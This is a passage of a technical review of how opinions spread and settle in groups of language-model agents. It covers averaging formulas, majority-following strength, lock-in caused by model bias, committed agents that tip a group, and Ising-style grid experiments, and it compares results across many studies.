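If all agents have the same total influence, the group's mean settles at

m\* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η/(1 − γ).

Here m₀ is the initial mean and m\* the final one. Plotting final means against initial means gives a line with slope 1 − κ. A slope of 1 means the group averaged its members' initial opinions, and a slope of 0 means it ended at the model's own answer wherever it started.

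For the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude had a slope of −0.07, so κ was close to 1. When asked alone, the model rated its agreement at about 2 out of 100, and the groups' starting means averaged about 48. The formula therefore predicts a shift of about −46 points, and the measured shift was −46.2.

On four debatable topics (remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified organisms), none of the four models moved the mean by more than 1.5 points. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups lowered the mean by 28 and 27 points, DeepSeek groups by 6.5 and Gemini groups by less than one. Gemini groups also left the mean almost unchanged on the flat-Earth claim.

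Opinions near 0 can't fall much further, which could distort these results. Yang therefore added questions whose answers lie inside the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). Qwen groups ended at the same value wherever they started, with a slope of 0.00. DeepSeek and Gemini groups had slopes of 1.01, so a group that started with a mean of 15 stayed near 15. Yang calls averaging the genuine form of consensus, but here it preserved a false answer that the model's own knowledge would have corrected.

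Yang used the test to reinterpret an influential early experiment. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 Turbo agents different personas and opinions and let them exchange short posts in pairs. The groups tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view, which the researchers attributed to a bias in the model. Yang argues that this explanation holds only for settled facts in some models, and that agreement on debatable claims comes from averaging.

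That extends Chuang and colleagues' finding more than it refutes it. All fifteen of their topics had known answers, so their experiment could not show what happens on debatable ones, and Yang's evidence comes from 2026 models. Chuang and colleagues also ran controls in which agents answered repeatedly without interacting, and these agents drifted toward the truth as well. Starting opinions still had some effect. When all ten agents began by strongly rejecting the claim that global warming is real, at −2 on a scale from −2 to +2, they moved only to −1.2.

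Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that groups average their views on debatable topics. Yazici and colleagues ran networks of 20 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds, on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. The groups usually reached agreement. However, DeGroot's formula correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups could turn against Bitcoin even when most agents had started in favour, and opinions on veganism tended to become more positive.

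The length of the discussions may explain part of the difference. If each round moves the mean 2% of the way to the model's own view, the group still has 90% of its initial distance from that view after five rounds, but only 20% after 80. Dhayalkar found this kind of accumulation in simulations based on the measured responses of eight small models. DeGroot's formula predicted the next round reasonably well but could predict the wrong final opinion. For three of the models, the starting mean had almost no effect on the mean after 30 rounds. The drift led groups based on four of the eight models to believe false claims.

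In Probine and colleagues' experiments, adding a pull toward one fixed opinion reduced the error in the predicted mean by up to 88%. Some of that pull may come from the software that scored the agents' posts, since a scorer biased toward one side would produce the same pattern. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) asked pairs of agents directly for their opinions and still found that, for most of six models, the model's own stance had more effect than the other agent did. They also asked about each statement in a negated form, to separate real opinions from a habit of agreeing with the prompt.

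A pull toward the model's own view can take agents outside the range of their starting opinions, which neither classical formula allows. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting value among the three. This happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

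Pokharel and Dantu then fitted a formula that gives each agent a hidden anchor, and tested it on runs they had left out of the fitting. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in the agents' movements, against about 5% for the classical formulas. For gpt-oss-20b, the classical formulas did better but explained only about 13%. The experiment used three agents and one task, which is too small to establish how common hidden anchors are. The built-in bias h is the corresponding tendency in choices between two options.

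### Disagreement that persists

Yang tested whether contact can also drive agents apart by giving them a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. With all five models, the agents either moved toward the neighbour or stayed where they were. When two communities started at opposite ends of the scale, the gap between them shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When the prompt gave the agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs, the gap stayed at 102% to 109%. Chuang and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that a strong instruction of this kind roughly doubled the spread of final opinions.

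Smaller models sometimes move away from a peer. Among Dhayalkar's eight models, this happened in 5% to 24% of exchanges between agents that disagreed by at least 30 percentage points. Dhayalkar's ratio doesn't separate a peer's influence from drift, so some of these movements may have happened without the peer.

A group can also stay divided without any such reaction. The written discussions among DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents ended with spreads of 59 to 76 points, though nobody had instructed the agents to resist. Yang describes these groups as plural or split, and uses "induced polarization" for the communities that the confirmation-bias prompt kept apart. The groups in the written discussions would also be polarized if they had formed two lasting camps, but four rounds are too few to tell whether they did.

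## Following the majority: the threshold between disorder and order

When agents choose between two options, one curve describes how an agent responds to the group. It shows the agent's chance of picking option A for each size of A's lead. A narrow lead grows into a clear majority if the curve is steep, but if it is shallow, leads fade and the group stays near an even split. A short calculation gives the steepness that separates the two outcomes.

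### Choosing between two meaningless letters

The best-known measurements come from De Marzo and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement. The researchers questioned one randomly chosen agent at a time, as in the later experiment on gender and energy policy, but started each group evenly split between two opinions named "k" and "z". In the prompt, they called the other agents "friends" but didn't ask for agreement. Each run lasted until agents had answered ten times on average.

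The letters had to be meaningless because models favour some words over others. Given "yes" and "no", the models strongly favoured "yes". They only slightly favoured one letter when given "k" and "z", and the researchers cancelled out this bias by swapping the two letters at random during the run.

*Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. It covers ten models, like the preprint, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. The newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from June 2024, so the measurements are now mainly of historical interest.

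### The majority force

To find the curve, the researchers presented agents with many different splits and recorded how often they chose each option. For nine of the ten models, the results came close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

P(m) is the chance that the agent chooses A when the collective opinion is m. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0. The majority force, β (beta), sets how steeply the curve rises. The agent's choice is a coin toss when β is 0, and the agent follows the majority, however narrow it is, when β is very large.

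Suppose 30 of 50 agents support A, so m is 0.2. The next agent chooses A 58% of the time if the majority force is 0.8, 69% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 10. The tenth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't fit the formula because it tended to go against narrow majorities.

The Curie–Weiss model of a magnet leads to the same formula. When the magnetization is m, a spin has energy −m if it points up and +m if it points down, in suitable units, and physics gives each state a weight of e^(−energy/temperature). If β stands for 1 divided by the temperature, the chance that the spin points up is

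e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(−βm)),

which is another way of writing ½[tanh(βm) + 1]. In 1963 the physicist Roy Glauber described how a magnet changes over time by repeatedly picking a spin and redrawing its direction with this kind of probability. The experiment follows the same steps, with agents in place of spins, so results about the magnet also apply to any group whose agents follow the curve.

The formula is a version of the logistic curve, which statisticians routinely use for the chance of choosing between two options, so the good fit doesn't mean that agents resemble atoms in any deeper way. The experiment adds the value of β for each model, from which the group's behaviour can be calculated. That value can depend on the prompt's wording. With two of five prompts, Llama 3 70B produced a very different curve that the formula fitted badly, and the same happened with one prompt for Claude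 3.5 Sonnet. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made no substantial difference.

### Why order begins at β = 1

If the group's lead is m, a newly questioned agent chooses A with probability P(m) and B with probability 1 − P(m). The expected lead among new answers is therefore 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). Each new answer replaces an old one, so the group's lead tends to grow if tanh(βm) is larger than m and to shrink if it is smaller. It stays the same on average when

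m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. To test whether a group will stay there, suppose chance gives A a tiny lead. For small values, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm. If β is below 1, A's lead among new answers is smaller than its lead in the group, so the group's lead fades. If β is above 1, A's lead among new answers is larger, and the group's lead grows until the tanh curve flattens out.

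A closer approximation, tanh(x) ≈ x − x³/3, shows where the growth stops. Putting it into the equation and dividing by m gives 1 = β − β³m²/3, so

m = ±√(3(β − 1)/β³).

This has a non-zero solution only if β is greater than 1. The plus sign means a lead for A and the minus sign a lead for B. The approximation is accurate only for β just above the threshold, but solving the original equation numerically gives the lead for any β.

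| Majority force β | Chance of choosing A when 30 of 50 support it | Long-run lead | Typical split among 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 0 | 25–25 |
| 1.2 | 62% | 0.66 | 41–9 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.96 | 49–1 |

Suppose a group starts with 35 agents for A and 15 for B, a lead of 0.4, and in each round all the agents answer again at the same time. With a majority force of 0.8, the expected lead falls to 0.31, then 0.24, then 0.19, and eventually disappears. With a majority force of 2, it rises to 0.66, then 0.87, then 0.94, and levels off at 0.96.

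El and colleagues studied a less artificial setting, fitting a more elaborate magnet model to about 10,000 of their groups discussing maths and politics. The model allowed for each agent's own leanings and for friendly and unfriendly connections. The fitted values put the groups on the ordered side of the threshold, which is consistent with agents' votes becoming firmer as they talked. Even so, in groups running on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3.5-9B, the initial majority weakened to a near-even split or lost in up to 11–12% of cases.

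### From a majority to full agreement

Above the threshold, the group keeps a lasting majority on one side but never becomes unanimous, because individual agents continue to leave the majority and return. With a majority force of 1.2, an agent facing the typical majority of 41 to 9 still chooses the less popular option 17% of the time.

De Marzo and his co-authors therefore distinguish three regimes. When β is below 1, no majority lasts. When β is between 1 and about (log N)/2, where N is the number of agents and log is the natural logarithm, a majority lasts but is not unanimous. When β is higher still, the whole group agrees.

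The second threshold depends on how many dissenters remain when nearly everyone chooses A, so that m is close to 1. The chance that the next agent picks B is then about e^(−2β), and a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. The group can easily reach full agreement once this number falls to about one, which happens when β is (log N)/2. For 50 agents the threshold is about 2.0, and for 1,000 it is about 3.5. This threshold depends on the size of the group, so it isn't a phase transition like the one at β = 1.

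The time a group needs to agree also changes at this point. In the Curie–Weiss model with a majority force of 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average and about a one-in-three chance of having none at any given moment. A group of 1,000 has about 21 dissenters, who would all have to switch before anyone else defected, and its chance of full agreement at any given moment is only a few in a billion. Each additional agent reduces that chance by roughly the same factor, so the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

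Above the second threshold, larger groups need only slightly longer to reach consensus. An early lead grows by a constant factor in each round of answers, and the number of dissenters later shrinks by a constant factor. Doubling the group therefore adds a fixed amount of time. The time is roughly proportional to log N, which rises from 3.9 for 50 agents to 6.9 for 1,000, so a group 20 times as large takes less than twice as long.

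In groups running on GPT-4 Turbo, the time closely matched the slow growth predicted for a majority force of 3.75. With Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, it grew slowly in small groups and then rose sharply in larger ones. Most of these averages come from five runs, but the researchers could afford only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

### Critical group sizes

As groups grew, the threshold rose and, for most of the 2024 models, the majority force fell. If only the threshold had changed, unanimity would have become harder more gradually. The critical group size is the size at which the majority force equals the threshold. ScienceAlert gives the published estimates as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

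In one simulation, De Marzo and his co-authors started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents. Whenever a group failed to agree in the time allowed, they split it according to the agents' latest opinions and let each part try again. After ten iterations, the original group had split into much smaller ones that stayed intact. A group of 25, for example, agreed quickly.

In the Curie–Weiss model, the dissenters change from one moment to the next. AlphaGalileo therefore overstates the model's prediction when it describes the limit as the size at which a group begins to split into two factions that each keep to their own decision. The lasting factions in the simulation formed because the researchers separated the agents. A group far above its critical size can also be nearly unanimous. With a majority force of 2, about 98% of 1,000 agents would hold the same opinion.

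Newer models may not have the same limit. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to nine models in a study of political and everyday opinions, adding a term for each model's built-in bias. When they increased the group size from 20 to 500 for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models also tended to have a higher majority force than smaller ones in the same family, although the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5.

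These results aren't directly comparable with those for meaningless letters, because the options and the prompt were both different. A majority force that stays constant as the group grows doesn't guarantee unanimity, because the threshold for full agreement rises from 2.0 with 50 agents to 3.1 with 500. A model with a constant force of 2.5 would exceed the threshold with 50 agents but not with 500.

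### Following a narrow majority in a long list

An agent that responded only to proportions would treat a split of 600 to 400 like one of 30 to 20, so its majority force wouldn't depend on group size. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the decline in majority force as groups grow is a failure of perception. Using the original prompt with six models, Itkin found that agents always followed a three-to-one majority, however long the list, but responded less strongly to narrow majorities as the list grew.

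Majority force fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but held steady at about 1.9 in DeepSeek's chat model. The reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities so consistently that their majority force stayed at the top of the measurable range. When Itkin added the exact count of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force also stopped falling.

Itkin's critical sizes are much larger than the original ones: about 900 for GPT-4o, and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. This is partly because Itkin defines the critical size as the point where the majority force falls to 1 and the majority disappears, whereas the original estimates use the point where unanimity is lost. DeepSeek has no limit by Itkin's definition, but by the original one, a majority force of 1.9 supports full agreement among only about 45 agents. Itkin also acknowledges that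 the test overestimates the majority force in small groups.

Models are much better at finding a narrow majority when asked to than at following one. In a control test, De Marzo and colleagues asked for the most frequent letter in a sequence of "k"s and "z"s. With 501 letters and splits between 40% and 60%, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (76%) or GPT-4 Turbo (75%). Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo agents couldn't follow the majority even in groups of 20. The researchers concluded that the decline comes from the social prompt, not from poor counting.

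Itkin ran a similar control with GPT-4o and found that its ability to name the more common opinion didn't decline with group size. Itkin takes this as support for the perception account, since it suggests that the longer prompt didn't make the difference in the test with the exact count. But it also means that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list. More likely, some models don't reliably work out the count when the prompt asks only which opinion they want to support. Giving them the count removes that step, and reasoning models may do it before they answer.

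### The comparison with human groups

De Marzo and his co-authors compared the models' critical sizes with Dunbar's number, a proposed limit on the size of human social groups that they put at about 200. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it in the 1990s from a relationship between brain structure and group size in primates. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have critical sizes above this limit.

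The two numbers measure different things. Dunbar's number is the number of relationships a person can maintain, and most estimates are between 150 and 300. *Relating size and functionality in human social networks through complexity* notes that it has no accepted explanation from first principles. The agents had no relationships to maintain, because each received a complete list of the others' choices. The researchers didn't give people the same task, but with enough time to count, people could probably also follow the majority in a list of 1,000 choices.

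The researchers also found that the critical size rose exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that humans fell close to the trend. But the trend is based on only a handful of models, and the human point isn't a measure of the same ability. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that following a majority is a basic ingredient of coordination but isn't evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

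*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares people and agents more directly, on the same problem. Shao used records of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao then created a matching group of agents for each human group and gave each agent one participant's initial answer.

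Among 98 groups, the agents reached full agreement more often than people did, by 34 percentage points when the model ran in chat mode and 44 points in reasoning mode. The human rate was hard to define because some people never posted, and it ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao scored them. However, the gaps were almost the same in 45 groups matched for participation. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the model couldn't rely on a memorized answer, groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

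### When agents are told to agree

De Marzo also told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) suggests that a shared goal isn't always enough. The researchers asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number. In each round, the agents simultaneously proposed numbers, explained their choices to the others, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when at least two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

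A run succeeded if all the agents ended on the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number, and none was trying to disrupt the group. Even so, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Many of the unsuccessful runs ran out of time.

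Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, although there weren't any. When the prompt instead said that everyone was honest and cooperative, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%, and groups took about half as long to agree.

The task is harder than choosing between two letters. With 51 possible numbers, there may be no majority to follow at first, and agents that answer at the same time can switch to each other's numbers and still disagree. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are also small models from 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest current models. The experiment does show that agents told to agree still need a workable way to settle on one option.

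Even agents that reliably follow a majority can get stuck in disagreement if they see only part of the group. In the colour-choosing game described in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, with most of the models, agents tended to choose the colour more common among their neighbours. But when groups running on Mistral Large failed to agree, most agents already had the same colour as most of their neighbours. They had no reason to switch, so both colours survived, and only a few agents occasionally changed. Letting the Mistral Large agents send one another private messages made agreement less likely.

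## Built-in bias, lock-in and the limits of the physics comparison

The threshold at β = 1 applies to agents with no preference between the two options. But on most questions, a model prefers one option. A group of its copies may then move to that option, or stay with the other because every agent sees a majority for it. Adding one number to the majority rule lets us calculate which groups can get stuck.

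### Adding a preference to the majority rule

For their 2026 experiments on political and everyday opinions, De Marzo and colleagues used the formula

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

As before, P(m) is the chance that an agent chooses A when the collective opinion is m, and β is the majority force. The new term, h, is the built-in bias, positive if the model leans toward A and negative if it leans toward B. An agent with a bias of 0.2 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to a lead of 0.2 for A. It is indifferent only when B leads by 0.2, for example by 30 supporters to 20 in a group of 50. If h is above 1, the agent leans toward A even when everyone else chooses B.

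Training can change a model's leaning. When Brockers and colleagues further trained a model on strongly opinionated statements, including misinformation, the opinion its conversations converged on shifted to match those statements.

The group's lead stays the same on average when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.1, three values of m satisfy this equation: 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. At 0.97, nearly all the agents choose A, the option they prefer, and at −0.93 nearly all choose B. The middle value is a tipping point. If B's lead is larger than 0.20, it tends to grow, and if it is smaller, the group tends to move to A.

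A group at −0.93 is locked in because an agent that sees 48 votes for B and 2 for A chooses A about 4% of the time. At an even split, the same agent would choose A 60% of the time. The table gives the results for a group of 50 with a majority force of 2.

| Bias toward A (h) | Chance of choosing A at an even split | Supporters B needs to keep its majority | Typical split when locked into B |
|---|---|---|---|
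| 0 | 50% | more than 25 | 49–1 |
| 0.1 | 60% | more than 30 | 48–2 |
| 0.2 | 69% | about 36 | 47–3 |
| 0.3 | 77% | B can't keep it | – |

### The boundary of lock-in

As the bias h toward A increases, the tipping point and the locked-in state move closer together until they meet. Beyond that value of h, the group always returns to A.

At the meeting point, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1. The curve's slope is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which equals β(1 − m²) wherever the curve meets the line. Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β), with a minus sign because B is in the lead. Rearranging the original equation gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting the value of m into this gives the largest bias that a locked-in group can withstand:

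h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh√(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441 ≈ 0.27. For β = 1.2 the limit is only 0.05, and for β = 3 it is 0.43. Agents that follow the majority more closely can therefore stay locked into an option despite a stronger bias against it. When β is 1 or less, lock-in is impossible.

Physicists call this boundary the spinodal line and the locked-in state metastable, because it lasts a long time but not forever. In a finite group, enough agents will eventually choose A by chance to carry the group past the tipping point. With 50 agents and a majority force of 2, the formula implies a wait of tens of thousands of rounds when h is 0.1, but only around a hundred when h is 0.2. (In one round, each agent answers once on average.) The wait grows exponentially with group size, so the boundary is blurred for small groups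 and sharpens as they grow.

### Which groups stayed locked in

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs were inside the lock-in region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For Gemma, the region included the choice between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, but not the one between renewable energy and fossil fuels. This matches the group experiments, in which only the gender question could end on either side. With Llama 3.1 8B, even that question always ended on the side the model was biased toward.

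To test the boundary directly, the researchers then picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten groups on each pair, starting with about 95% of the agents supporting the disfavoured option. Groups tended to stay with the disfavoured option when the pair was inside the region, and returned to the preferred option when it was outside.

This is good evidence, because the researchers calculated the boundary from individual agents' responses and then checked it against the behaviour of whole groups. The shares are less certain, because β and h changed enough across five versions of the prompt to move some pairs across the boundary, although agents always followed the same S-shaped curve. The bias also tended to shrink as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, so larger groups may be easier to lock in. The researchers turned reasoning off, or down to its minimum, in the models that offer it,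 so the results may not apply to current models that reason before answering.

The paper calls a locked-in group "misaligned", meaning only that the group supports the option its own model disfavours. The 100 pairs include matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs and pizza versus pasta, and on political questions the model's preference isn't necessarily the better one.

Experiments with naming games also support the idea of lock-in. In these games, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word, relying on their memory of earlier meetings instead of a list of everyone's choices. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) analysed such games for very large populations. Most combinations of model and word pair had either one stable outcome, agreement on the favoured word, or two, agreement on either word. The few exceptions included "old" and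 "young", on which large Llama populations never fully agreed.

### Temporary agents with a lasting effect

If either opinion can be stable in a group, a temporary push can permanently switch the group from one to the other. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding committed agents, which always support one option.

Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. If all the committed agents support B, the ordinary agents see a collective opinion of (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m. Substituting this into the equation gives the number of committed agents needed to tip the group. Suppose 50 ordinary agents have a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.1 toward A, and nearly all support A. Fourteen agents committed to B reduce A's lead without overturning it, but 15 tip the group to B. If those 15 then leave, the group stays with B because the bias is below the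 limit of 0.27. Bringing the group back takes only six agents committed to A, since the bias also favors A.

In the experiment on the gender question, the researchers added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones running on Gemma 3 27B. The ordinary agents switched to favoring classification by biological sex and kept that opinion after the committed agents left. On the energy question, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. The 50 ordinary agents went back to favoring renewables once the committed agents left.

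The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the only trace of the intervention was the list of current opinions each agent saw. To measure how much the group's opinion depended on its past, which physicists call hysteresis, the researchers changed the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of committed agents on the same side, the group could hold opposite opinions depending on the direction of the change.

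Delay may explain some of that gap. The researchers allowed 50 steps after each change, and elsewhere in the paper a step is one agent's answer. If that also applies here, the average agent answered only once before the next measurements began. The experiment in which the committed agents left is therefore more convincing evidence of lasting change.

Across models and questions, the observed tipping points clustered around the calculated ones. In some cases, fewer than one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to tip the group. The researchers also point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, whether or not these are representative. A few accounts that post more than the others could have the same effect as a larger group, and so could an invented list of peers shown to a single agent.

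### Agents on a grid

These experiments suggest that conformity can overcome a model's preference, but Cristiano De Nobili's *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* reports almost the opposite. De Nobili arranged copies of one model on a square grid of 10 to 35 agents per side, joining opposite edges so that every agent had four neighbours. Each agent saw its neighbours' "yes" or "no" states and chose its own. De Nobili tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, at sampling temperatures from 0.05 to about 3.2.

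When nearly every agent on such a grid answers "yes", they may be following their neighbours or they may all have the same preference. De Nobili separated the two with logistic regression, a standard method for relating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome to other variables. Let k be the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", which can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The regression fits

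log(chance of "yes" / chance of "no") = 2(h′ + Jk).

The coupling J measures the effect of the neighbours, and h′ measures the bias on this scale. Suppose agents answer "yes" 80% of the time when their neighbours are evenly split, and 90% of the time when three say "yes" and one says "no". The logarithm of the odds is 1.39 in the first case, so h′ is 0.69. In the second case it is 2.20, a rise of 0.81 for a change of 2 in k, so J is 0.20. If the neighbours made no difference, J would be zero, however often the agents said "yes".

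Llama had the strongest coupling. At the lowest temperature, its coupling J was about 0.35 and its bias h′ about 2.8, so an agent surrounded by four "no" answers would still say "yes" about 94% of the time. Phi's coupling was close to zero at every temperature. Mistral's was between 0.1 and 0.2, with a large margin of error, and its bias remained substantial throughout. De Nobili concludes that agreement in these groups came mostly from a shared preference and should count as little more than one agent's opinion repeated.

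De Nobili's ratio of bias to coupling, about 8 for Llama, somewhat overstates how much the bias outweighs the neighbours' influence, because the coupling, J, is the effect of a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have a combined effect of 1.4, which is half the bias.

### Three models, three exponents

The grid also allows a stricter test of the physics comparison. At a magnet's critical temperature, patches of aligned spins form at every scale up to the whole magnet, and the magnetization fluctuates widely. Physicists measure these fluctuations with the susceptibility, which here is the number of agents times the variance of |m|, divided by the temperature. In the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet with interacting neighbours, the peak susceptibility on a flat grid grows as the side length to the power of 1.75, so doubling the side makes the peak about 3.4 times as high.

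Very different systems have the same value of this exponent if their transitions are of the same type, which physicists call universality. If groups of agents had an Ising-type transition, all three models should have exponents near 1.75. De Nobili measured 1.02 ± 0.05 for Llama, 1.75 ± 0.13 for Phi and 2.01 ± 0.04 for Mistral, which is evidence against all three having the same type of transition.

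De Nobili considers the exact match between Phi's exponent and the Ising value a coincidence. Large aligned patches can form only if neighbours influence one another, and Phi's agents hardly responded to theirs. Phi's bias fell from about 2.7 to almost zero within a narrow range of temperatures, which De Nobili believes produced a sharp peak that happened to grow at the Ising rate. Phi's grids had only 10 to 24 agents per side, too small a range to establish an exponent with confidence.

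De Nobili, less convincingly, attributes Mistral's exponent to ordinary random fluctuations in a group dominated by bias. If agents fluctuate independently, the exponent should be 0, because the variance of m is inversely proportional to group size and the susceptibility therefore stays constant.

A more likely cause is how De Nobili combined the runs. To offset the preference for "yes", De Nobili swapped the two labels in half the runs. Mistral groups reached an m of about +1.0 with the normal labels but only −0.5 with the swapped ones. Pooling these runs gives |m| a variance of about 0.06 even if nothing fluctuates within any run. For the largest grid, with 1,225 agents, that variance alone produces a susceptibility of about 64, close to the measured peak of roughly 80. This contribution grows with the square of the side length.

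Phi's exponent isn't fully explained either, since agents that ignore their neighbours should also give 0. Differences between runs, or some influence that the regression missed, could have raised it. Either way, the exponent isn't good evidence of an Ising transition.

### Conformity or shared preference

The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | De Nobili |
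|---|---|---|
| Models | nine, mostly 8 to 32 billion parameters, two commercial | three, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters |
| Peers each agent sees | 49 in most runs | 4 |
| Choice | 100 pairs of named opinions | "yes" or "no", with no question attached |
| Sampling temperature | 0.2 | 0.05 to about 3.2 |
| Main finding | the majority can often outweigh bias | bias outweighs the neighbours |

The grid results are consistent with the others once they are converted to the same scale. With four neighbours, β equals 4J and h equals h′/(4J). Llama's values at the lowest temperature then become a majority force of 1.4 and a bias of 2, which is far above the lock-in limit of 0.11 for that majority force. So the formula that predicts lock-in for Gemma on the gender question also predicts that Llama agents on the grid will all say "yes".

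Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of words. De Marzo's team found in 2024 that models strongly favour "yes" over "no". A prompt with no topic can't reveal a stance, so the bias on the grid is mainly a preference for a word. It doesn't show how strongly the same models would favour one side on immigration or energy.

Model size matters too. Larger models tended to have a higher majority force in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, where Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, also followed the majority relatively weakly. The number of visible peers may also matter. The bias tended to be weaker in larger groups in those experiments, but even the smallest had 20 agents, so the effect of seeing only four peers is unknown. It could be large, since some models in Yang's measurements responded much more to five neighbours than to one.

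Even Llama 3.1 8B can depend heavily on its peers. El and colleagues tried to predict how agents running the model would vote next in discussions of maths and politics. Under their scoring method, always predicting that an agent would keep its opinion would score 50%. A formula that used only the persona and the question scored 48% to 50%, while one that included the connected agents' votes scored 77% to 82%.

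However, the choice of questions made this result more likely. El and colleagues kept only the questions on which agents gave the most varied answers, which removed those where the model had a strong preference. They also told agents which peers they tended to agree with. How much a group depends on bias or conformity therefore varies with the model, the question and the prompt, and one can infer little from agreement on one question about how the same agents reached agreement on another.

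### Sampling temperature is a poor stand-in for heat

Experimental results also differ on whether sampling temperature matters. De Marzo and colleagues found no significant difference between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 for two models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, by Maya Okawa, treats temperature as the main control parameter. When ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments and revised them after reading one another's proposals, low temperatures quickly led to portfolios concentrated in the United States, and higher temperatures weakened this bias.

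The source of the randomness may explain the difference. De Marzo's team shuffled the list of opinions and gave the agents new random names for every answer. Two agents facing the same majority therefore received different prompts and could answer differently even at a temperature of zero. On the grid, where the prompts contained only four states, most of the randomness had to come from sampling. Raising the temperature there also weakened both J and h′, at rates that differed between models. In a magnet, by contrast, heating does not change the strength of the pull between neighbours.

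A low temperature can also produce agreement without conformity, since it turns a slight preference into a nearly certain answer. Okawa fitted a conformity parameter to each of 11 models and found negative values for the GPT models, meaning their agents tended to move away from the others' choices. Yet groups running on GPT-4.1 Nano came close to unanimity at low temperatures, which a shared bias can explain but a conformity threshold can't.

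Okawa's equations predict weaker agreement when models have different biases, because their response curves partly cancel. Okawa tested this on groups of three agents choosing between the letters O and I, with a controlled push toward one letter. Groups running on a single model ended with an average m between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the push. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing models will help less if they all lean the same way, and De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated across their 100 questions.

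### How far the comparison holds

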